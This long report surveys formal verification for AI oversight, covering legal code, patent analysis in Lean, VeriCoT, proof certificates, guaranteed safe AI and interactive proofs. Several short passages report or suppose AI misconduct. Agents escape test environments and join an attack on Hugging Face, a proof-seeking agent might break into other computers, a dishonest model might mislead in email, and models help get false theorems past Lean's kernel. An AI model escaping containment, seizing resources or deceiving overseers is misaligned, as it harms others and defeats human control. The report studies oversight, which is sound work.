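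Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to prove that the main steps in translating Catala into ordinary code preserve its meaning. They also found a bug in the French government's program for calculating family benefits. Their proof is about the compiler, so it can't show that the lawyer and programmer who wrote a Catala program understood the statute correctly. Testing can find some of the mistakes in such a program, and *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that automatically explores the paths through it.

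### What a legal proof can't settle

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of law. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, and legislators can't foresee all the doubtful ones.

Suppose Charlie leaves his job and goes to university. He spends 150 nights a year at Bob's house and the rest in a student hall. He no longer qualifies if "lives with a parent" means spending most nights there, but he probably does if it means having a permanent home there. Someone could write either definition in Lean and get a valid proof, but neither proof would show which definition is legally correct.

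The two sides in a legal dispute, unlike mathematicians checking a formal statement, want different readings of the text, and there may be no settled reading until a court gives one.

Sergot and colleagues handled vague terms with qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". These answers at least show the overseer what she still has to decide. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* objects that a user's view of good character may differ from a court's, and only the court's view is authoritative. The program also leaves out case law. There was none when Sadri translated the act in 1983, but the translation becomes less reliable as courts interpret the act.

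*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a language called s(LAW) that gives several answers when the law is ambiguous, depending on how someone resolves the ambiguity. This helps when there are only a few readings, but a statute with ten independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has 1,024 possible combinations of readings.

Facts can be disputed as well. Bob may say that Charlie sleeps at home, while a neighbour says that Charlie moved out. Burden-of-proof rules determine who loses in court if the evidence is evenly balanced, and another language, PROLEG, can apply them. But someone still has to decide whether the evidence is evenly balanced, which depends on whether they believe Bob.

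### A patent analysis in Lean

Patent law combines strict rules with much judgement. A patent claim defines an invention by a list of features, called limitations, and a product literally infringes the claim only if it has all of them. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that leaves the judgement to a machine-learning model and uses Lean to check the calculations that follow.

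His example is an invented claim about computer memory. Its first three limitations are a circuit board, memory devices mounted on the board, and an arrangement of those devices into groups called ranks. The model compares each limitation with the product's documents and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Here the scores are 0.90, 0.87 and 0.82. The limitations also have weights, which are 0.3, 1 and 2. A score counts only if everything that the limitation depends on has reached a threshold of 0.65. All three scores count in this case, so the weighted average, called coverage, is:

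```
(0.3 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.87 + 2 × 0.82) / (0.3 + 1 + 2) ≈ 84.2%
```

The system also covers four other kinds of analysis, such as whether a company can sell a product without infringing a patent. Much less of that work has been through Lean:

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| The limitations don't depend on each other in a circle | Proved in Lean |
| Coverage is between 0% and 100% and matches the formula | Proved in Lean |
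| The program that writes coverage certificates is correct | Proved in Lean |
| Raising a score never lowers coverage | Argued informally |
| The methods for the other four analyses are correct | Mostly argued informally |
| The programs that write certificates for those analyses | Described but not formally specified |
| The list of limitations and the match scores | Supplied by the model, with no proof |

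The parts without proofs strongly affect the result. The full example has 15 limitations and 82.3% coverage. Under another reading of the claim, the score for the ranks falls from 0.82 to 0.58, below the threshold, so three limitations that depend on the ranks count as zero and coverage falls by 23.3 percentage points. Lean could certify the calculation under either reading.

High coverage also doesn't mean that a product infringes. Suppose a claim has 20 equally weighted limitations and a product perfectly matches all but one. If none of the others depends on the missing limitation, the product's coverage is 95%, but it doesn't literally infringe the claim.

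The system also has to apply a single rule where courts disagree. Inventors often narrow their claims while arguing with the patent office, and courts may later stop them from reclaiming what they gave up. Koomullil treats anything given up in argument as permanently lost, but notes that some courts have allowed exceptions. In those courts, a valid certificate could have a wrong legal conclusion. His only case study has no real product, patent history or court judgment, so how often this would happen is unknown.

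### Checking ordinary-language reasoning step by step

Most questions people ask a language model don't come with formal rules. Safe and HERMES, the systems described earlier that check a model's steps in Lean, work on mathematics, where Mathlib already defines most of the terms. For an answer about benefits or medicine, someone has to supply the definitions and the premises.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, have a language model supply them. Their example uses the benefits rule above without the exception. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. VeriCoT handles each step of the model's reasoning as follows:

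1. A language model translates the step into logic. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" becomes `age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18`.
2. A solver called Z3 checks whether the translated step contradicts what is already established, or follows from it.
3. If it does neither, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, the documents or common sense. Here it adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth.
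4. The solver checks whether the step now follows. If it does, VeriCoT accepts the step and moves on to the next.

An answer passes if every step does. A step can fail because it contradicts something, because it has too little support or because VeriCoT can't translate it.

It is easy to make mistakes about such logic without a solver, as Feng and colleagues do when they write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the step had said that Charlie was at most 15. The premise implies only that he is at most 18, which is consistent with his being at most 15, so the step would fail for lack of support instead. To find a contradiction, VeriCoT would need another premise, such as that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

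Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The questions came from ProofWriter, which uses small sets of made-up facts and rules, from BioASQ, which covers biomedical research, and from SARA, which covers American tax law. The figures for answers that failed follow from the others:

| Questions | Answers that passed | Correct if passed | Correct if failed | Correct overall |
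|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

Passing is good evidence that an answer is correct on the made-up rules, but much weaker evidence on the other questions. Of 1,000 tax answers, 152 would pass, and about 20 of those would be wrong. Of the 848 that failed, about 668 would be right. An overseer who used only the answers that passed would discard most of the correct ones and still be wrong about one time in eight.

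Coverage is low partly because ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated. When the researchers turned off the search for missing premises, only 0.6% of the tax answers passed. But the search adds a risk that the model will invent a premise to make a bad step follow. Feng and colleagues had a language model judge the premises, and it rated 83.9% of the common-sense premises for tax questions acceptable. If an answer needed four such premises, each with an independent 83.9% chance of being acceptable, all four would be acceptable only about half the time.

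The model may also miss a premise. Suppose the benefits document gives the exception for full-time work on a later page, and the model finds only the general rule. Every step of the argument that Charlie qualifies would follow from the premises, so the answer would pass the check.

When an answer failed the check, the researchers could show the model the errors and have it try again. This raised the pass rate on tax questions from 15.2% to 25.2%, but the share of passing answers that were correct fell slightly, from 87.0% to 85.5%.

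Amazon Web Services, where most of the paper's authors work, sells a related service called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a document, such as a company leave policy, and the service turns it into logical rules for the customer to review. It then translates a chatbot's answers into logic and checks them against those rules. One advantage over VeriCoT is that people can correct the rules once, before anyone asks a question, instead of relying on new premises for every answer.

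Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. This is Amazon's own best-case figure, and it doesn't measure coverage, the share of answers that get a verdict. A checker that gave a verdict on only 15 answers in 100 could be right about nearly all of those 15 and still leave people to check the other 85.

### Certificates for language-model pipelines

Many AI products are pipelines that combine a language model with other software for searching documents, splitting answers into separate claims or carrying out actions. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil extends his patent design to these products. Lean checks the calculations that use the model's output, and a certificate may list as an assumption that the software correctly judged whether a document supports a claim.

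One certificate is meant to catch answers that are mostly right but contain a dangerous error. Suppose a medical tool recommends a drug, and the documents support 95% of its answer, but the drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug. An average support score would hide the problem. The certificate therefore counts contradictions separately, and the system withholds the answer if there are too many.

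Koomullil tested this on general-knowledge questions, after planting contradictions in some of the material. The check caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other cases. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% to catch them all. The result is promising, but he revised his hypotheses between versions of the experiment, and planted contradictions may be easier to detect than natural ones.

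Another certificate concerns document search software, which represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for documents with similar numbers. The certificate applies only if rewording a text changes these numbers less than changing its meaning does. This condition held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short queries chosen to be difficult. The proof is equally valid for both, but the certificate doesn't cover most of those queries.

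For agents that act on a computer, the design requires each action to meet conditions that Lean can check. In a test with files, the checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, but this was well short of his target of 95%. They didn't block any legitimate deletions or similar actions. The unsafe actions that got through had met every condition as written, so the conditions were incomplete. Koomullil could see from a log of these actions which conditions he needed to extend.

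Koomullil also proposes a summary card for each answer, with one of four verdicts: certified, partial, residue or abstain. He has specified the card in Lean but not yet compiled it. "Residue" means the system has removed the claims it couldn't certify and kept the rest. He proves that this method keeps as much of the answer as possible, measured by the weight of its claims.

Removing a claim can change what the remaining ones imply. Suppose a system answers that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit, and adds that those who work full time don't. If the documents disagree about the exception, the system might remove the exception and keep the general rule. Every remaining claim would have a certificate, but a 20-year-old who lives with a parent and works full time would conclude that he qualifies.

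## What a proof lets an overseer rely on

A certificate is most useful when the overseer cannot check the answer herself. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that two engineers at Purdue University gave groups of coding agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the engineers estimate a full review would take them months.

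Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that work faster or better than their supervisors. Miranda argues that formal proof offers a solution. Models write text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it and trust it. He thinks oversight is still possible because checking an answer doesn't have to mean reading all of it. When an answer comes with a Lean proof, the overseer has to understand only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and Lean's kernel checks the rest. She can therefore accept work from a system she doesn't trust, even if it is far better at mathematics than she is.

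Miranda admits that shallow reading remains a danger, because someone who skims the statement has checked nothing. He also suggests that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. But the trouble over what it means for Charlie to live with a parent suggests that it would take time to agree on a definition of love.

### A limit on the risk of error

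Suppose a checker has accepted a proof. If the checker was right, the formal statement matches the question and the assumptions hold, then the answer is true. So if the overseer is wrong to rely on the answer, at least one of these three links has failed. This gives an upper limit on her risk:

```
P(she wrongly relies on the answer)
    ≤ P(the checker erred)
    + P(the statement is wrong)
    + P(the assumptions fail)
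```

The limit holds even if the failures are related, for example because the same model wrote both the statement and the proof. The actual risk may be lower, since an assumption can fail without making the answer false.

The three probabilities have to be for answers that passed the check. Weak statements can be much more common among proved statements than in the whole collection, as in the earlier example of 100 formal statements.

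Here are some invented values for two theorems. The first is about prime numbers and needs a few new definitions. The second is about software for a hospital pump and is intended to mean that the pump never gives a patient more than 10 mg of a drug in any 60 minutes.

| | Prime numbers | Hospital pump |
|---|---|---|
| The checker erred | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The statement is wrong | 1% | 3% |
| The assumptions fail | Almost 0% | 10% |
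| Upper limit on the risk | About 1.1% | 13.1% |

For the theorem about primes, the main risk is that the statement is wrong, because the only assumptions are the axioms of ordinary mathematics. The pump's statement could also be wrong. If it limited the dose in each clock hour rather than in any 60-minute period, the pump could give 10 mg at 2:55 and another 10 mg at 3:05.

The assumptions are a bigger worry for the pump. The proof might assume that the bag contains 1 mg of the drug per millilitre, that each turn of the motor delivers a certain volume, and that the clock is right. If a nurse hangs a bag of double strength, the patient could get 20 mg in an hour even though the software does exactly what the theorem requires. Ten assumptions, each with a 1% chance of failing, are enough to give the 10% in the table.

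The overseer can use the sum to decide where to focus her effort. A second kernel that made checker errors ten times rarer would lower the pump's limit by only 0.09 percentage points. Having the pump scan the label on the bag would lower the limit by 0.9 points if it made the wrong strength ten times less likely. For the theorem about primes, she would gain most from another reader or a few more sanity theorems.

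Without a formal proof, she would need to add a fourth term for mistakes in the reasoning itself. For a hard problem, this term could be larger than the other three combined, and a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its size, as the forecasts of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra showed. The main benefit of a formal proof is that it removes this term. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which sets out the plans of a British research programme, trust becomes concentrated in specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so people need to audit these most carefully.

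### What the limit leaves out

The sum covers only the risk that the answer is false, but a true answer can also do harm. Suppose a model proved that a new method quickly finds the prime factors of very large numbers. Criminals could use the method to break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers, and they would know from the proof that it works. A theorem might also be harmless but useless, and then the money spent searching for it was wasted.

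The model may also do harm while it looks for a proof. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents escaped their closed environments, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Those agents weren't looking for proofs, but an agent searching for a proof could also break into other computers to get more processing power, and the kernel would still accept its proof.

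The overseer also cannot infer from a valid proof how the model behaves elsewhere. Lean rejects invalid steps, so even a dishonest model must write a valid proof to have it accepted. The same model could still mislead her in an email, where nothing checks its claims, and its stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. She can reduce these risks by restricting what the system can do and monitoring what it does. Some researchers want to go further and prove that the system itself is safe.

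### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches to AI safety with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

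For a simple example, take a self-driving car in a street lined with parked vans. The safety specification is that the car never hits a pedestrian who steps out in front of it. The world model assumes that the car starts to brake within half a second, that it then slows by at least 7 metres per second every second, and that pedestrians step out no less than 10 metres ahead. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs at most this distance to stop:

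```
0.5·v + v²/14
```

At 30 km/h the result is 9.1 metres, so the verifier can prove that the car is safe at any speed up to that. At 50 km/h it is 20.7 metres, and the proof fails. The AI that drives the car can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a simple program stops it from exceeding 30 km/h. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise don't require anyone to understand the AI if the verifier can show that its output is safe.

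On an icy road the car might slow by only 2 metres per second each second, and would need 21.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want such cars to monitor whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and to switch to a more cautious backup system if they don't.

People are especially hard to model. The world model can allow a range of pedestrian behaviour instead of predicting what a pedestrian will do, but the proof then has to cover all of it. This makes the guarantee more reliable but the car less useful. If pedestrians might step out only 2 metres ahead, the highest speed the verifier can prove safe is about 10 km/h.

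The paper ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Ordinary language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything that people might want in any situation |
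| Verifier | Standard tests | A proved limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A theorem about a sorting function comes close to needing no world model. A household robot needs a very detailed one.

Dalrymple and colleagues believe that tests alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss a failure that users or attackers later find. They note that OpenAI's researchers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers with better theories later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for using mathematical models, but those engineers estimated the loads and added a safety margin rather than proving that their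 bridges would stand.

### How an error in the world model adds up

The world model will contain mistakes, and the paper gives a simple formula for their effect. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps according to the model, then the system is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

Suppose a system takes one step per second and the world model is wrong once in a million steps. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the guarantee for a day is about 92%. For a year it is practically zero, so the proof provides no useful assurance over that time. The system may still go a year without an accident, since most mistakes in the model may be harmless. A 99% guarantee for a year would require a model that is wrong no more than about once in three billion steps.

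### The claim that nothing else will work

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a much stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* than in the later paper they helped to write. They argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at least as well as people across a very wide range of tasks), because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

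One proposal would extend proof-carrying code to the physical world. Without a proof of safety, processors would not run programs, drones would not fly, and DNA synthesizers would not make DNA. A terrorist group with a powerful AI model would then be blocked at every stage of an attack.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI can't "fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". This is true if the checker is perfect, but in the summer of 2026 AI models helped find several ways to get false theorems past Lean's kernel. Better checkers can reduce this risk. The more serious problem is that a machine may not behave as the theorem about it assumes.

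Critics such as Fetzer argue that engineers can prove things only about a mathematical description of a system. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain design errors this way, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely.

Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless is much harder, because it would require a model of everything the sequence could do in a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell, while a person has tens of trillions of more complicated cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes such a proof as wildly beyond the state of the art and says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple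 and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect understanding of physics couldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Engineers could prove a less ambitious theorem, that the software of a DNA synthesizer never lets it make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This proof would be useful, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new virus they had designed.

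An engineer can prove that her program never accesses memory it shouldn't, but to prove that it never causes damage anywhere on the internet, she would need models of all the other programs it might contact, including their undiscovered bugs.

Buyers would also have to know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. A manufacturer could publish a valid proof for one design and sell another, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it. Ammann counts this among the problems her programme still has to solve.

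### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the approach reply that engineers don't have to verify every possible machine and can design machines whose proofs are manageable, just as the car is easier to verify with a fixed speed limit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. Their definition allows for limits on the probability of harm, whereas the critics mainly object to claims of certainty. The two sides are closer on this point than the title of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper suggests.

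Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs a model good enough for just one plan to succeed, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, but as with verified software, making the assumptions explicit doesn't make them more likely to be true.

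*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues against treating this as a replacement for work on the safety of AI itself. Developers who built only verified tools would struggle to compete with those who built general AI systems.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and medicine with mathematical guarantees of safety. The agency hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

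The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, the new director, now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The agency has moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof, which it expects ordinary AI agents to be able to use. It also cancelled a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes.

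The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity because, according to ARIA (2025), it needs to have an effect sooner and feedback comes much faster in information technology. With AI, more people can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and power grids and water systems have become easier targets because they now rely on the internet. In an encouraging precedent, verified software from an American military project called HACMS withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The work of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, but AI may now be able to do most of it.

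The agency doesn't say that the critics were right about the physical world, and some of its existing projects there continue. But secure software needs a much simpler world model than an energy grid does, so the programme now concentrates on cases where the assumptions are a smaller part of the risk. It is too early to judge the results. ARIA opened another call for proposals in September 2026, with a first deadline at the end of October.

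### What people can prove about a neural network

Engineers can verify some narrow properties of a neural network directly. Suppose a network correctly identifies a photograph of a stop sign. An engineer may want to prove that it will still do so if every pixel becomes up to 1% lighter or darker. There are too many possible images to test, so a verification tool calculates the range of values that each part of the network could produce.

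A tiny network shows how this works. Its input x is between −1 and 1, and it has two units, a and b, and an output y:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b
```

The engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1. The tool first finds that a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it ignores that a and b can't both be positive. The tool can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and y equals x. If x is negative, then a is 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which completes the proof.

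Each unit may double the number of cases, so 100 units could require about 10³⁰ cases. Practical tools avoid most of the splitting by calculating more precise ranges. Researchers compare the tools in an annual competition. The organizers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost, and entrants must choose their settings before the final test problems are public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared the tools' speed and the size of the problems they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

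A proof of this kind covers one photograph and its close variants. It doesn't cover a stop sign with graffiti on it. If the network had mistaken the sign in the photograph for a speed limit sign, the engineer could prove that it would make the same mistake on those variants.

Language models are much harder to verify because they are far larger than the networks that people usually verify, and nobody has a mathematical specification for never helping a criminal. Tegmark and Omohundro consider their inner workings too messy for easy verification, so they want to use neural networks to discover useful methods and then convert those methods into ordinary programs that people can verify. *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk that develops this argument, describes a small example. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and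 proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm correctly adds any two numbers. Addition is easy to specify and people already knew how to do it, so the example gives little evidence about whether the method would work for a chatbot.

Ammann's programme is pursuing another method for networks that control machines. The network comes with a function that gives every state of the machine a number, a little like its energy. If the number falls at every step until the machine reaches the desired state, the machine must settle there. For instance, if a controller halves the machine's distance from its target at each step, the function can be the square of that distance, which falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. Finding such a function for a complicated machine can be very hard, but an AI system can search for one, and checking it is much easier.

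### Models that prove each answer

A self-proving model tries to prove each answer it gives, so nobody needs a proof about the whole network. Amit and colleagues introduced the idea, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes such a model as demonstrating the correctness of its outputs to a fixed verifier. Suppose someone asks for the largest number that divides both 91 and 35. The model answers 7 and adds that 7 = 2 × 91 − 5 × 35. The verifier confirms this equation and checks that 7 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide 2 × 91 − 5 × 35, which is 7, so no number larger than 7 can divide both.

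Other questions need a conversation, called an interactive proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines this as an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who can make random choices. Suppose a model claims that two computer networks are wired differently, even if someone ignores the names of the computers. The overseer can test the claim as follows:

1. She secretly picks one of the two networks at random.
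2. She shuffles the names of its computers and shows the result to the model.
3. The model has to tell her which network she picked.
4. She repeats this 20 times and accepts the claim if the model is right every time.

If the wiring is different, a capable model can always answer correctly. If the wiring is the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either original, so the model can only guess, however intelligent it is. Its chance of being right 20 times in a row is then 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

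The overseer therefore has a known limit on the chance that this check accepts a false claim, whereas the kernel of a proof assistant should never accept an invalid proof. The limit applies to each attempt, so if a model makes a million false claims, one will probably get through. Her bound must also still account for two other sources of error, since she may have copied the wiring wrongly or asked about the wrong networks.

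Training can make a self-proving model succeed on most questions of a certain kind, but the model may still fail to prove a correct answer to any particular question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes limits that hold against every strategy a prover might use from limits on the average error over a set of tasks. An overseer who distrusts the model needs the first kind of limit for false answers, but an average is enough for the model's success rate because a failed proof only wastes her time.

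People can easily write a verifier's rules for checking common divisors, but not for judging whether a piece of medical advice is harmful. *Neural Interactive Proofs* therefore studies verifiers that are trained networks, but the overseer then needs a reason to trust the verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* keeps the verifier fixed and lets it make a limited number of queries to an outside source of answers, which could be a person's judgement.

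A person can also act as the verifier, but people make mistakes. If the overseer wrongly marks one correct reply in 100 as incorrect, she will reject a true claim about the two networks 18% of the time over 20 rounds (1 − 0.99²⁰). Predictable choices can do more damage. If she picks the first network 90% of the time and the model detects this, it can answer "the first" in every round, and a false claim will pass all 20 rounds about 12% of the time instead of once in a million.
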